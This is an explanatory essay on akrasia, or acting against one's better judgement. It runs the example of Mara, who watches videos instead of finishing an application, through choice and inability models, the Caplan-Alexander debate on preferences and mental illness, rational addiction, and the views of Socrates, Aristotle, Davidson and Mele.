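# Knowing the right action and not taking it: choice, inability and conflict within a person

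## Knowing what to do and not doing it

Akrasia is intentionally doing one thing while judging that another available action would be better. The Greek word combines a negation with *kratos*, strength, which here means power over oneself in the face of temptation. Philosophers writing in English also call it incontinence or weakness of will. Someone might have a third drink, leave essays unmarked or stay on their phone at one in the morning while judging that it would be better not to. Philosophers since Plato have argued over whether anybody really acts this way, and economists and psychologists have developed their own accounts of why people fail to do what they say they should.

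Mara must finish an application tonight. She has the documents, a working laptop and enough time, and she slept well. She has thought about it and judges that she should finish. She could also tidy her desk or watch videos. She watches videos on and off, feeling guilty, until it is too late to send the application.

One way to model Mara is as someone who chose badly. An option set lists the actions that, according to the model, are open to a person at the moment of choice. In this choice model, Mara's option set is {finish, tidy, watch}. She ranks finishing highest but chooses to watch anyway.

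On the inability model, Mara's option set is only {tidy, watch}, because a constraint removed finishing before she chose. A constraint is anything that removes an action from the option set, as paralysis removes walking. Mara is not paralysed, so the constraint would have to lie in her executive control, the mental capacities that hold a goal in mind, resist impulses and start or stop actions. The blog essay *82. Deadlock in the Parliament of the Self* (2026) describes such an evening from the inside. The writer is rested and has set the time aside, yet keeps opening social media and closing it again in shame, and some capacity to get going seems to have come "unplugged". The essay describes the feeling well, but it is weak evidence that the writer was unable to start, since a person who could have started, but found starting very unpleasant, might report the same feeling.

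All that an onlooker could record is that Mara watched videos, and both models predict that.

The choice and inability models differ over what the evening shows about Mara's preferences. A preference is a ranking of options, which can be inferred either from what a person does or from what she judges best. On the choice model, these two rankings clash, because Mara judges finishing better than watching videos but chooses the videos. On the inability model, they need not clash, because finishing was not an option open to her. Her behaviour shows that she ranks videos above tidying but shows nothing about how she ranks finishing, just as a diner's order shows nothing about the dishes that had run out.

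Suppose Mara thinks that tidying her desk would at least be a better use of the evening than watching videos. Then the inability model explains why she didn't finish her original task, but not why she watched videos. The philosopher Alfred Mele (2005), in *Weakness of the Will*, makes this point with a dieter called Bob, who thinks it best to order a salad but orders a steak. Even if Bob was unable to order the salad, showing that he was compelled to order the steak takes a further argument, because the menu also had a hamburger. A defender of the inability model has to either say that Mara was also unable to tidy or admit that she chose the worse of her two remaining options, which is akrasia again on a smaller scale.

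The word "available" in the definition of akrasia does not settle the matter in favour of the choice model if it describes the situation as Mara sees it. She believes she can finish, but she may be wrong.

### A part that knows and a part that acts

People also often describe evenings like Mara's by saying that part of her knew what to do while another part controlled the mouse. A subagent is a part of a person modelled as having its own goals or beliefs and some influence over what the person does. Kaj Sotala, who has written at length on such models, gives the everyday version as "one part of me wants X, but another part of me wants Y instead". He adds that the parts may be less like agents than the name implies, and could be different sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time.

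The description has some merit. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* asks how a mind made of subagents with different goals and no straightforward hierarchy could behave coherently. Roughly, a person is coherent if she switches to a better strategy for reaching her goals when she becomes aware of one. Mara is aware of a better strategy and doesn't switch. That is not very surprising if her mind is made of subagents, since many ways of combining the preferences of several agents fail to give a consistent ranking.

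But it does not yet settle which of the two models is right. Suppose one part of Mara wants the application sent and another wants relief from thinking about it. Perhaps the part that wants relief had sole control of the evening, and nothing the planning part could do would have got the document open. Then finishing was not an option for Mara, and this is the inability model with more detail. Or perhaps both parts had a say, and the planning part would have won if a little more had been at stake, in which case finishing was an option she didn't take.

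Accounts that divide a person into parts can therefore treat the failure to act as either choice or inability. Jeff Sebo (2014), in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia*, argues that a person can rationally do what she thinks best for "part of me" while acting against what she thinks best for "me", which sounds much like choosing. The philosopher Tamar Schapiro also divides the person, into a deciding self and an instinctive "inner animal". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), she holds that the inner animal generates pressure to act before the deciding self has weighed in, and that the weak-willed person lets it carry on instead of deciding. Schapiro describes this as abandoning one's post. It is a strange kind of choice, and on her view arguably not an action at all, but people who abandon a post were able to stay at it. A verdict on Mara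 requires an account of how control passes between the parts, and of whether the option set belongs to each part or to Mara as a whole.

### Cases that only look like akrasia

A person's better judgement is their verdict, all things considered, on what it would be best to do. Judging that an option is better in one respect is not enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jimmy chooses chocolate mousse over dry cereal while knowing that the cereal is healthier. His choice isn't puzzling, because he thinks the mousse is the better dessert overall. Mara would be in the same position if she thought that finishing would be better only for her career and that a quiet evening mattered more.

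The verdict must also be her own. Mele requires it to be about what is best by the agent's own values and desires, rather than by a common standard she does not endorse. If "I should finish" means only that Mara's parents would think so, she can watch videos without any conflict. She must also hold the verdict while she acts.

Small changes to the story turn it into something else:

- *Ignorance.* Mara believes that the deadline is next week. She does what seems best to her, on a false belief.
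- *Change of mind.* At nine o'clock she decides that the job isn't worth having. Her evening now conflicts with what she thought at six, and akrasia needs a conflict with what she thinks at the time.
- *Forgetting.* The application slips her mind. Asked about it she would say at once that she should be writing, but that verdict plays no part in her thinking while the videos run.
- *Physical incapacity.* The power fails and her laptop dies. Finishing is gone from the option set on any model, and nobody would look for an explanation in her will.

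Akrasia must also be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* give the case of a parent who judges it best to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes so violently that an arm flies up and hits the switch. Turning on the light went against the parent's judgment but wasn't intentional, so it isn't akrasia.

Akrasia is easily confused with weakness of will. In 1999 the philosopher Richard Holton argued that what people ordinarily call weakness of will is unreasonably giving up a resolution. A resolution, in his sense, is an intention formed to hold out against an inclination one expects to feel later. If Mara resolved on Monday to write tonight because she knew she would not feel like it, and then gives in, she is weak-willed in Holton's sense even if she has persuaded herself that watching videos is best. If she never resolved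 anything, and judges tonight that she should write but watches videos anyway, she is akratic without being weak-willed. In the original story Mara is certainly akratic, and whether she is also weak-willed depends on what she had resolved beforehand.

### Socrates and Aristotle

The dispute goes back at least to Plato's *Protagoras* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). Socrates says there that most people believe many who know what is best "refuse to perform it, though they have the power", because pleasure, pain or fear overcomes them. On this view, any other force can drag knowledge about like a slave. Socrates disagrees. He gets his listeners to agree that people call some pleasures bad only because they lead to pain or to the loss of greater pleasures, so that "good" and "pleasant" come to the same thing. Saying that a man does wrong because pleasure overcame him is then the same as saying that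 he does wrong because the good overcame him, which Socrates finds ridiculous. He concludes that being overcome can only mean taking a greater evil in exchange for a lesser good.

Plato's Socrates explains that trade by comparing it to eyesight. Pleasures and pains, like objects, look larger close up than far away, so a person without the skill of measuring them misjudges their size. Socrates concludes that being overcome by pleasure is ignorance, and that nobody who knows or even believes that better actions are possible will carry on with worse ones, "if he is free to do the better ones".

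So Socrates would say that Mara misjudges how the pleasure of the videos compares with the harm of a missed application. The argument has at least two weak points. First, it depends on treating the good as pleasure, and a reader who rejects that has no reason to accept the swap of words. Second, a thing can look large without the viewer believing that it is. Someone who knows that the far tower is the taller one still sees it as small, and Mara may likewise feel the pull of the videos while knowing exactly how much harm they will do her. Scholars still disagree about what Plato meant by the passage. The clause about freedom is still useful, because it leaves inability as the other way to explain Mara. R. M. Hare reached a similar position in the 1950s. He held that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to act now, and is physically and psychologically able to, does so. An apparent case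 of akrasia must then involve someone who is unable to act or who doesn't really mean the judgment. Most philosophers now accept the common view that Socrates attacked, and Donald Davidson posed the puzzle of how it could be true in a 1970 paper.

Aristotle took the common view more seriously. In *The Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates the akratic person from the profligate one, who thinks that he ought to pursue such pleasures without limit. Akratic people are swayed by passion but never come to believe this, so he considers them the better of the two. *Book 7* also divides akrasia into two kinds, weakness and impetuosity. Weak people deliberate and reach a conclusion but fail to stand by it because of their emotions. Impetuous people are led by emotion without having deliberated. Mara is weak in this sense; if she were impetuous, she would have clicked on the first video before asking herself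 what the evening was for.

It is less clear how far Aristotle departs from Socrates. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alternate Readings of Aristotle on Akrasia*, sets out two interpretations. The first is that Aristotle means only that emotion is sometimes a stronger motive than reason, and that nobody counts as having practical knowledge unless they act on it. Kraut finds this hard to defend, since Aristotle also says that the akratic person's ignorance later dissolves and the knowledge returns. A failure to act cannot dissolve later. The second interpretation, which seems more likely, is that the akratic person sees clearly what to do, loses some of that clarity when the emotion arrives, and recovers it when the emotion passes. If so, Mara at the height of her evening says "I should be writing" somewhat as an actor says a line. Aristotle would then be closer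 to Socrates than he first appears, and neither account would fit Mara if she saw clearly throughout.

### What depends on the answer

Suppose a friend offers Mara a large sum of money if she sends the application tonight. On the choice model, the money makes finishing more attractive, and enough of it should get her to finish. On the inability model, the prize depends on an action she can't take, so she will fail to finish and feel worse about it. Incentives attached to her other options would still work. If she were charged for every video, she might tidy the desk instead. Real cases are less clear, because finishing may be possible but very unpleasant, and enough unpleasantness is hard to tell from an inability until someone quantifies the stakes.

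Advice differs in the same way. Mele lists ways to resist a temptation while facing it, such as keeping one's attention off its attractions, promising oneself a reward, or picturing a wedge of chocolate pie as a wedge of chewing tobacco. These all require some remaining self-control. If Mara has none left by nine o'clock, the useful advice is about what to do at noon. The kind of akrasia matters as well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle thought excitable people more curable than those who deliberate and then don't abide by their decision. That seems plausible, since a warning can help someone who acts before thinking, but Mara has already had the thought it would prompt.

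Christine Tappolet's survey *Weakness of Will* observes that we hold people responsible for akratic actions. This suggests we think of those actions as free, because it would seem unfair to blame someone for an urge they could not resist. At most we could blame them for never having developed the capacity to resist it, which is a different failing. Our habit of blaming is some evidence that people believe akratic actions are free, but not much evidence that they are right, since we may be blaming people unfairly. Aristotle was ready to forgive those who struggle and then give in to something overwhelming, such as the pain of a snakebite or a fit of laughter, but he was surprised by those who give in to what most people can withstand. By that standard, whether to forgive Mara depends largely on how many people in her position would have closed the videos.

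Finally, someone who wants to help Mara has to decide which of her wishes to go by, and even her better judgement can be mistaken. The philosopher Nomi Arpaly, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, describes Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who always concludes that she should persevere and always discounts her growing restlessness and sadness. The subject doesn't suit her talents. If she quits one day on impulse, against her better judgement, she does what she has most reason to do. Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's reasoning is still at fault, because she flouts her own conclusion. Both could be true. Mara might be watching the same videos whether the job would suit her and she simply can't get started, or she would hate it. A friend who blocks the video sites for the evening is doing her a favour in the first case, but in the second is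 helping her towards a job she would hate.

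## The view that people do what they prefer

A friend who went only by what Mara did that evening, and ignored what she said about it, would conclude that she preferred watching videos to finishing the application. Economists often infer preferences from behaviour like this. In *The Economics of Szasz*, Bryan Caplan (2006) applies the method to the mentally ill, whom even economists usually exempt from it, and argues that most mental illnesses are just unusual preferences. Mara isn't ill, but his argument is relevant to her because it covers harder cases than hers. If a man who loses his job and his family through drinking is doing what he prefers, it is hard to see why the same wouldn't be true of someone who wastes one evening.

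Caplan builds on Thomas Szasz, a psychiatrist who spent decades arguing that mental illness is a myth. Szasz accepted that people behave in strange and destructive ways, but he objected that a psychiatric diagnosis is a moral judgement about such behaviour, phrased to sound like a medical finding. Caplan thinks elementary economics supports Szasz's view.

### Budgets and tastes

Consumer theory explains what people do by their preferences and a budget constraint, which limits what they can have. Caplan asks where illness fits in this scheme and answers that physical illness shrinks the budget.

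He illustrates this with a person who divides 24 hours between walking and resting. When healthy, she walks three miles an hour. Each hour of rest she gives up lets her walk three more miles, so a graph of the distance she can cover against the hours she rests is a straight line. With influenza she manages perhaps two miles an hour. The line is then lower everywhere except at the point where she rests all day, and some walks she could take when healthy lie beyond it. Caplan's second diagram adds a loss of endurance. She collapses after a few miles, so the line has a kink beyond which giving up more rest gets her no further. He treats bodily states as goods too. A normal temperature is outside the budget of someone with influenza, and not sneezing is outside the budget of someone with a cold.

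Caplan can't find a similar shift in alcoholism. In his view, a heavy drinker is able to abstain, but his taste for alcohol is so strong that he will risk his career and family for it. He describes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) as a strong dislike of work combined with a strong taste for variety. The diagnostic manual describes people with ADHD as having "difficulty" sustaining attention, and Caplan thinks "disliking" would do just as well. As for their forgetfulness, he remarks that nobody accuses a boy with ADHD of forgetting to play video games. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because video games hold a boy's attention for him. A boy who was bad at directing his own attention would also remember the games and forget the homework.

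Caplan calls these preferences extreme because few people share or condone them and they have large consequences for a person's life. They can still be consistent. Economists mainly require preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C, and a man who puts drink above everything meets that requirement more reliably than most people do. Caplan also doesn't think brain science can settle whether something is a preference or a constraint. If researchers found a chemical that perfectly tracked the love of chocolate, they would have found the biological basis of a preference, and nobody would start calling that preference a constraint.

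### The gun-to-the-head test

Some cases are hard to classify. Caplan has a little control over his heartbeat, for example, but couldn't slow it to ten beats a minute. He proposes the gun-to-the-head test, which asks whether a change in incentives alone would change what the person does. By this test, a paralysed man is unable to walk, because he wouldn't walk even at gunpoint. An alcoholic who stops drinking when someone points a gun at him was already able to stop, but preferred to drink.

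Few people are threatened with a gun, but Caplan points out that much weaker incentives often work. Users of hard drugs buy less when the price rises, and many heavy users will abstain for a moderate payment. Some psychiatric wards pay patients in tokens, which they can exchange for snacks or magazines. These patients become cleaner and less violent, and some talk less about their delusions.

Mara would surely send the application at gunpoint. By Caplan's test, then, finishing was open to her and she preferred the videos.

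The test assumes that whatever a person can do under threat of death, he can also do at any other time, a premise Kevin Corcoran identified in a 2023 post on Econlib, an economics site. Caplan allows that the test can mistake a preference for a constraint, because someone who cared about one thing more than his life would take the bullet even though he could have complied. So behaviour that stays the same at gunpoint is strong evidence of a constraint, but not proof.

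### Regret as an excuse

Drinkers often say that they want to stop, and Mara says that she wanted to finish. Caplan gives such statements little weight. In his 2006 paper he says that expressing regret is "an excellent way to deflect social and legal sanctions". A drinker who announced that he valued whisky above his children would be treated worse than one who said he couldn't help it, so drinkers have a strong incentive to claim helplessness whether or not the claim is true. In 2020 Caplan added that the excuse is so convenient that people who offer it don't experience it as deception. He compares it to declining a party by saying "I can't come" when the truth is "I don't want to".

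The psychiatrist Scott Alexander had objected to this in a 2015 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Contra Caplan on Mental Illness*. He describes an alcoholic who hits bottom, goes sober and attends Alcoholics Anonymous three times a week for three years. Then the man has a terrible day and binges. He is so ashamed that he attempts suicide, and after doctors revive him he goes back to his meetings. If all this is a performance to avoid blame, it harms him far more than the blame would have, since few people would condemn him for one night's drinking.

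Caplan replied that people often feel conflict and remorse without being sick. Judas betrayed Jesus, felt guilty and hanged himself, and nobody infers that he had a disease. That is a fair point about disease. But Judas's remorse was presumably sincere, and once Caplan accepts that the drinker's is too, he can no longer explain it as a way of managing other people's opinions. The explanation fits Mara even less well, because she feels guilty when she is alone in her room.

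Caplan also concedes in his paper that models of divided or inconsistent selves might fit a moderate drug user who wants to quit, but he objects that they don't fit the hard-core addict "whose only wish is to be left alone to pursue his habit". Alexander thinks this concedes nearly the whole argument, since most people with mental disorders want to be rid of them, and he estimates that about 95% of psychiatric outpatients come by free choice. Caplan answered that he had never endorsed divided-self models. He had meant that anyone who does endorse them must conclude, oddly, that the people whom everyone considers most severely ill are not ill at all. Whoever is right about psychiatry, Caplan's argument best fits the contented addict, who is not akratic because akrasia concerns people who think they should be doing something else.

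### Alice, Bob and the itch

Alexander's main objection in 2015 was that the distinction between preferences and constraints doesn't separate mental from physical illness. Alice has depression and ADHD. She calls in sick because she lacks the energy to go in, can't concentrate on her work, and spends her evenings in bed. Bob usually works 14-hour days and trains for a marathon, but this week he has flu, so he goes home early, can't concentrate, and lies in bed. Both behave the same way, and both would like to be working. Yet Caplan says that Alice has different preferences, while Bob has tighter constraints. Alexander suspects that Caplan is relying on assumptions about the causes, which may also be alike. Bob is tired because his immune system is signalling his brain to save energy. On one theory of depression that Alexander finds plausible, Alice's immune system is sending the same signal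 by mistake.

Caplan answered that illness can change both ability and desire. When he is sick, he can bench-press less weight, and he also feels less like lifting. Someone who is sick of his job loses only the desire. Caplan thinks ability and desire cover every case, because a person who did something either wanted to do it or had to.

The reply still counts Bob as constrained, but only because of something he doesn't care about. Alexander made this point days later in Slate Star Codex's *Contra Contra Contra Caplan On Psych* (2020). People mind flu because they feel too ill to work, which Caplan has just classed as a change in desire, and not because it lowers their bench press. If a slight loss of strength is enough to make flu a real illness, Alexander expects that a determined search would find a similar loss in depression. His later, better examples are that depression can impair memory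 and that a person having a panic attack can't choose to have a normal heartbeat.

Some other illnesses don't even reduce how much a person can bench press. Alexander once had a form of shingles that causes intense itching with no visible rash. He would have sat on his hands and not scratched if someone had held a gun to his head, and he thinks he could have suppressed a cough in the same way. Someone with a migraine lies groaning in a dark room, but would go to a loud, bright party to avoid being shot. The test implies that these patients have acquired a preference for scratching, coughing or groaning in the dark.

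Anyone who says the migraine is different because it hurts is no longer arguing from behaviour alone, and a depressed person can also say that she is miserable. Threatening her with a gun will get her out of bed, but it won't stop the misery any more than it would stop an itch. In *Sure, Whatever, Let's Try Another Contra Caplan On Mental Illness*, Alexander (2023) concludes that the itchy patient has both a preference and a constraint, because he can choose whether to scratch but not whether he suffers if he doesn't.

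This is probably the best objection in the exchange, and Caplan's own diagrams can represent it. If not sneezing is a good that a cold puts out of reach, then an evening without craving is a good that alcoholism puts out of reach. The drinker can have a sober evening, but only an unpleasant one. He might rank a comfortable sober evening first, as his neighbour does, and drink because he can't have one. We could then infer from his behaviour how he ranks drunkenness against miserable sobriety, but little about how he would rank drink against his family if staying sober were easy.

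Any preference can be redescribed as a constraint in the same way, which is a problem for Alexander's side. He admits that one could describe a taste for Pepsi as the constraint of suffering slightly when one drinks Coke. He thinks there is no sharp line between the two descriptions, and that which is more useful depends on how easily the person can satisfy the desire, whether they are happy to have it, and whether other people consider it normal. Caplan would object to the last criterion, since he and Szasz accuse psychiatrists of enforcing social approval.

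### Preferences about preferences

In a 2019 Econlib post called *The Depression Preference*, Caplan had already responded to the case of a depressed person who doesn't want to be depressed. He argues that people have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their preferences. Nobody chooses to have the gene that makes coriander taste foul, but people who have it can eat coriander and strongly prefer not to. Likewise, many alcoholics would remove their craving if they could, but given that craving, they prefer to drink. Caplan sees nothing pathological in a mismatch between preferences and meta-preferences, since almost everyone would like to be less lazy or more patient.

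He concludes that people with extreme preferences could act differently, that they respond to incentives, and that they can look for better ways of living with the preferences they have. He grants that physical illnesses can respond to incentives too, since pressure to lose weight can reverse a person's diabetes. But that takes time, whereas a drinker could immediately heed a spouse who says "I'm divorcing you unless you stop drinking right now."

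A reader of the post who had worked in a psychiatric hospital described a case that doesn't fit this view. A doctor told a depressed patient, who badly wanted to leave, that she could go once they had managed a conversation without her crying. She needed several more days to get through fifteen minutes. This is one anecdote from a comment section, but the patient responded slowly to a strong and immediate incentive.

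Meta-preferences explain some of what people say about their failures, but they don't amount to akrasia. A drinker who would press the button may also think that, given his craving, another drink is best for him tonight. If he has it, he acts on his better judgement and only regrets being the sort of person for whom that is best. Mara, by contrast, thinks she should finish the application tonight, even given the reluctance she feels.

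Alexander accepts the idea of meta-preferences but objects to the vocabulary. If "preference" covers both the drinker's craving and his wish to look after his children, it is easy to slide from "he did what he preferred" to "he got what he wanted". In his 2020 reply he therefore calls the preferences that a person endorses "goals" and the ones they would rather not have "urges". He imagines a machine that gives Caplan a constant urge to slap himself in the face. Caplan doesn't enjoy the slapping or think it sensible. He could resist in theory, but he never does, and he loses his job and his friends. Everyone would agree that he should find and smash the machine. Alexander then notes that a streptococcal infection can cause some childhood cases of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), which might give a child the urge to wash her hands fifty times a day. He sees no reason to treat her differently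 from the machine's victim.

Alexander admits that an urge one doesn't endorse is not always a disease. A gay man in a strict religious community may wish he were straight, and a person of normal weight may wish for less appetite to look like a supermodel. Caplan had used the first case against psychiatry, noting that many gay people in 1960 would have pressed a button to become straight. Alexander doesn't claim to have a clear rule for such cases. But the distinction between goals and urges is useful even if it can't define illness, because calling both "preferences" obscures the conflict between them.

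### Sobriety at 190, drinking at 180

To show how urges can defeat goals, Alexander borrows a model from research on lampreys, a kind of jawless fish. Parts of the lamprey's brain produce rival plans, such as hunting or hiding under a rock, and the stronger the case for a plan, the more dopamine comes with it. Another region, the pallium, carries out the plan with the most dopamine. Alexander doesn't claim that human brains work exactly like this, but he uses the model to tell a story about an imaginary Bryan, with invented numbers for the strength of each motive.

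Bryan's desire to work hard and take care of his family has a strength of 100. He has no urge to drink himself to death, so he doesn't. Then a genetic engineer gives him every known risk gene for alcoholism, plus crippling anxiety.

| What happens | Sobriety | Drinking | What Bryan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| He acquires the genes and the anxiety | 100 | 200 | Drinks |
| He takes naltrexone, a drug against alcoholism (−20 for drinking) | 100 | 180 | Drinks |
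| He joins Alcoholics Anonymous, where his status depends on staying sober (+20) | 120 | 180 | Drinks |
| A therapist has him picture what he loves about his family (+10) | 130 | 180 | Drinks |
| His boss threatens to fire him (+20) | 150 | 180 | Drinks |
| He deposits $20,000 that he will lose if he drinks within a year (+20) | 170 | 180 | Drinks |
| He reads a book on how to think about choices over time (+20) | 190 | 180 | Stays sober |
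| A friend dies, and alcohol would dull the grief (+20 for drinking) | 190 | 200 | Drinks |
| He stops going to his meetings (−20 for sobriety) | 170 | 200 | Drinks |

Alexander tells the last two steps together, but the arithmetic shows that either would have been enough to cause the relapse. Bryan needed all six kinds of help to get to 190 against 180, and without even the weakest of them, the therapist's exercise, the two sides would have tied. The boss's threat moved him as much as the medication did, but because it left him at 150 against 180, an observer might have wrongly concluded that he doesn't respond to incentives. Until something else closes the gap, the threat only results in Bryan losing his job.

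Much of the example is compatible with Caplan's view. Incentives matter, and a threat or a deposit counts in the sum in the same way as a drug. A gun would count too. In a companion example, where a mother misses her child's wedding because of a migraine, Alexander puts the fear of death at 9,999. Caplan could relabel both columns "strength of preference" and predict the same behaviour in every row.

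Alexander denies that the winning number measures what is good for Bryan, or what Bryan wants in any sense that should reassure his friends. The 200 is the strength of an urge that Bryan would pay to be rid of, and all his steps in the middle of the table are attempts to beat it. When he drinks at 170 against 180, he is no closer to getting what he wants than he was at 100 against 200. Alexander seems to be right about this. If a motive wins, we know it was strong, but we need a further argument to show that satisfying it makes the person better off.

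He is less convincing when he says that people can't resist their urges. If an itch outweighs the wish to look dignified during a speech, he writes, "I never had a chance." But in his model that is true of every action, because people always do whatever has the larger number. A woman who spends a quiet weekend reading a book she loves never had a chance of doing anything else. An irresistible urge differs from an ordinary liking only in how much it would take to outweigh it. The model explains why Bryan drinks, but it doesn't show that he was unable to stop.

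Chandra Sripada (2022), in *Mental Disorders Involve Limits on Control, Not Extreme Preferences*, rejects a premise that Caplan shares with the lamprey model, that the strongest desire always produces the action. If it does, an observer can infer from any intentional act what the person most wanted. Sripada thinks that people also have a limited capacity to regulate their urges, and that when this capacity falls short, they can act on an urge even if they most want to do something else. Someone with OCD can resist any one urge to wash, but may face hundreds in a day. If he refrains from washing once at gunpoint, that is therefore poor evidence that he could have resisted every urge.

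### Rational addiction

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the view that people do what they prefer its most developed formal version in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their addict plans his whole life so as to maximise

$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\sigma t}\,u(c_t, S_t, y_t)\,dt, \qquad \frac{dS_t}{dt} = c_t - \delta S_t$$

Here $c$ is how much he consumes of the addictive good, $y$ is everything else he consumes, and $\sigma$ is the rate at which he discounts the future. $S$ is a stock of past consumption, which grows as he smokes or drinks and wears off at the rate $\delta$. In a harmful addiction, a larger stock makes him worse off but also makes the next cigarette more valuable to him. The good is addictive if this second effect is strong enough that smoking more today leads him to smoke more tomorrow, even though he foresees the damage.

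The main prediction is that addicts respond to future prices. If the government announces that cigarettes will cost more next year, a rational smoker cuts down now, because smoking today will make him want more cigarettes when they are expensive. A smoker who never looked ahead would not cut down until the price rose. The model also predicts that a permanent price rise has a larger effect in the long run than at first, since the stock of past consumption takes time to shrink. Becker and Murphy, with Michael Grossman, later found some support for both predictions in American cigarette sales. But this shows only that smokers look ahead to some extent, and a smoker who does so may still smoke more today than he thinks he should.

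In Becker and Murphy's model, an addict may be miserable, and may have started because of a divorce or a lost job, but he would be more miserable if someone stopped him. He has no use for the $20,000 deposit in Alexander's table. He expects to drink next month only if drinking is then the best option by the standards he holds now, so a penalty for drinking could only make him worse off. Some real drinkers do ask for such penalties, which counts against the model as an account of them. Caplan thinks there are few of these people, and remarks that if divided selves mattered much in practice, stickK, a company that sells contracts with such penalties, would be a tech giant.

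## The view that people freely choose what they judge worse

Most philosophers today would agree with Caplan that Mara could have finished the application and chose to watch videos instead, but they would deny that her choice shows what she thought best. They would say she acted freely and intentionally while judging that she should be writing, which makes her choice irrational by her own standards. In *Self-control and Akrasia*, Christine Tappolet traces this view's wide acceptance to Davidson's 1970 paper, "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?".

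Tappolet thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who denies that people freely choose what they judge worse (akrasia), because the definition contains no obvious contradiction and it is easy to imagine people who fit it. They can be calm when they do it, as in an example from J. L. Austin. A college serves an ice-cream bombe with one segment for each person at High Table, and Austin takes two. He doesn't snatch them or wolf them down, and he remarks that people often give in to temptation "with calm and even with finesse".

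Jeanette Kennett argues that such an action can be free, even though free action seems to require control and akrasia is a failure of self-control. She distinguishes two abilities that are both called "self-control". Intentional self-control is the ability to do what one intends, and normative self-control is the ability to act in line with one's self, which philosophers since Aristotle have usually identified with one's reason. Mara has intentional self-control all evening, since she picks the videos she wants and skips the dull ones, and she fails only at normative self-control.

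### Davidson's three principles

Davidson rejected the attempts, from Socrates onwards, to explain akrasia away by denying that the person acted intentionally, voluntarily and with full knowledge. He thought that such actions certainly happen, and that they are puzzling because they conflict with two principles that seem obviously true. Holton (2009), in *Akrasia*, a set of lecture notes, lays out the conflict as three claims, which come to this:

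- **P1.** Someone who wants to do *x* more than *y*, and thinks she is free to do either, will do *x* if she intentionally does one of them.
- **P2.** Someone who judges *x* better than *y* wants to do *x* more than *y*.
- **P3.** People sometimes act akratically. They intentionally do *y* while judging *x* better and thinking that they are free to do either.

Mara judges finishing better than watching, so by P2 she wants to finish more than she wants to watch. She also thinks she is free to do either. By P1, if she intentionally does one of the two, she finishes, yet she intentionally watches videos.

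P2 is hard to give up altogether. R. M. Hare pointed out that if judging an action best had no special connection with doing it, akrasia would be no odder than thinking one stone the roundest in the area and picking up another. Michael Bratman added that working out what is best to do would then matter no more to action than working out what is chic to do, unless one happened to care about doing what is best.

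The puzzle can arise without a moral conflict or the pull of pleasure. In one of Davidson's examples, retold in Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, he is lying in bed when he remembers that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He judges that, all things considered, it would be better to stay in bed and get a good night's sleep, but he gets up and brushes them anyway. This is akrasia, even though brushing one's teeth is not very tempting.

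### What "all things considered" means

Davidson's solution is to keep all three claims and argue that they concern different judgements. When Mara thinks about her evening, she starts with judgements of this form:

> In light of *r*, *x* is better than *y*.

Here *r* is some reason. In light of her career, finishing is better than watching. In light of how dull the form is, watching is better than finishing. She can accept both without contradiction only because she isn't entitled to drop the "in light of" clause from either. If she could drop it from both, she could conclude that finishing is better than watching and that watching is better than finishing.

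Next she weighs her reasons together, so that *r* includes everything she considers relevant, and judges that in light of all of it finishing is better. This is her judgement "all things considered". Davidson's key claim is that this judgement is still conditional, like those about her career and the dull form. She can accept that her reasons favour finishing without yet concluding outright that finishing is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her to Hercule Poirot, who may see that all his evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without having concluded that Mustard is the murderer.

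The outright conclusion has a simpler form:

> *x* is better than *y*.

Davidson equates this unconditional judgement with an intention, and he thinks people always act on it. Normally it follows from a judgement that takes everything into account. Holton explains that, on Davidson's theory, it follows in akrasia from a judgement based on only some of the reasons. Mara judges that finishing is better given everything, and that watching is better given only the fun. She draws the unconditional conclusion that watching is better from the second judgement, and she watches.

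All three claims can now be true. P1 and P2 are about unconditional judgements, and Mara's unconditional judgement favours the videos, so her choice fits both claims. P3 is about the conditional judgement that takes in all her reasons, and she acts against that judgement.

Mara hasn't contradicted herself, but she has acted irrationally. Davidson says that a rational person follows the principle of continence: "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". Holton compares it to the rule that one should believe the hypothesis that the evidence as a whole supports. Mara is like a detective who weighs all the evidence and then arrests the suspect whom a single clue points to. She has a reason to watch videos, since they are fun, but by her own judgment she has no adequate reason to watch them rather than finish. Davidson thinks that such a person cannot fully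 make sense of what she is doing.

That describes Mara's mistake without explaining why she made it. In later work, Davidson used the idea of a divided mind to explain it. *A Critique of Davidson on Weakness of the Will* objects that if something other than a reason causes the outright judgement, the person is free only in a weak sense when she acts on it. Davidson has a partial answer, because the fun of the videos is a reason and Mara acts on it. But no reason of hers explains why she based her outright judgement on the fun, and the objection seems right about that step.

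### Sam and the bottle of wine

The more common objection is that Davidson's account allows for the wrong cases. Bratman describes Sam, who is depressed and has drunk much of a bottle of wine, although he has to be up early with a clear head. A friend asks how he can think it would be best to drink. Sam replies that he isn't stupid enough to think so, and that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway.

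Davidson has to say that Sam has judged only that his reasons, taken together, favour abstaining. If Sam had concluded outright that abstaining is better, by P2 he would want to abstain more than he wants to drink, and by P1 he wouldn't be drinking. But nothing in the story suggests that Sam, like Poirot, is still waiting to draw a conclusion. The only evidence that he hasn't drawn one is that he is drinking, which is evidence only if we already know that Davidson's principles are true. The same objection applies to Hare's theory, which also rules out cases like Sam's.

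The objection seems to succeed, so either P1 or P2, as Davidson intended them, must be false. Sripada thinks people can act on an urge when they most want to do something else, which amounts to denying P1. Alfred Mele denies P2.

### Wanting more what one rates lower

Mele's explanation of akrasia in *Weakness of the Will* rests on two claims. The first is that people normally reach their better judgement partly by evaluating the things they desire. The second is that a desire's motivational strength (its power to produce action) doesn't always match that evaluation. If both are true, it isn't surprising that Mara can rate finishing above watching and still have a stronger desire to watch.

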